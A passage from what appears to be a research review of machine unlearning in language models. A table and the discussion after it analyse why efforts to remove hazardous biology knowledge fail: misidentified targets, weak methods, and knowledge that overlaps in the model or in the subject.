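| Li and colleagues' method erased introductory virology | Unidentified target | The forget and retain texts differed in general biology as well as in hazard |
| STEREO destroyed most neighbouring concepts | Weak method | SLD erased the same targets on the same model with far less damage |
| Unlearned models still ranked correct answers first | Weak method | The knowledge was still in the weights |
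| Unlearning biology cost more in some models than in others | Overlap in the model | The data and the unlearning methods were the same |
| A model deduces a deleted fact from those it kept | Overlap in the subject | The retained facts imply the deleted one |
| Removing the skill of finding flaws also prevents repairs | Overlap in the subject | Both tasks need the same skill |

The causes can also combine. Unlearning methods usually include a penalty for damaging the retain set. If hazardous and benign knowledge share structure, the easiest way to prevent hazardous answers without that damage may be to suppress them near the output, so overlap could be one reason why methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. It is also unclear why Orgad and colleagues could not prune factual recall on its own. Facts and harmful answers might share weights, or the scoring method might have been too crude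 to separate them.

Anthropic reports that deleting one of Roland and colleagues' trained-in modules removed the kind of knowledge that later unlearning only suppressed. Both approaches used the same domains, so failure to identify the target is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two models had also learned the material differently, so the difference could come from either overlap or the unlearning method. Wybitul and colleagues' experiment separates these explanations better because it applied the same methods to every model. Disentangling the model reduced the loss of benign knowledge by up to three-quarters. The remaining loss could come from the methods, from entanglement that masking missed, or from what biology has in common with the rest of an encyclopaedia.
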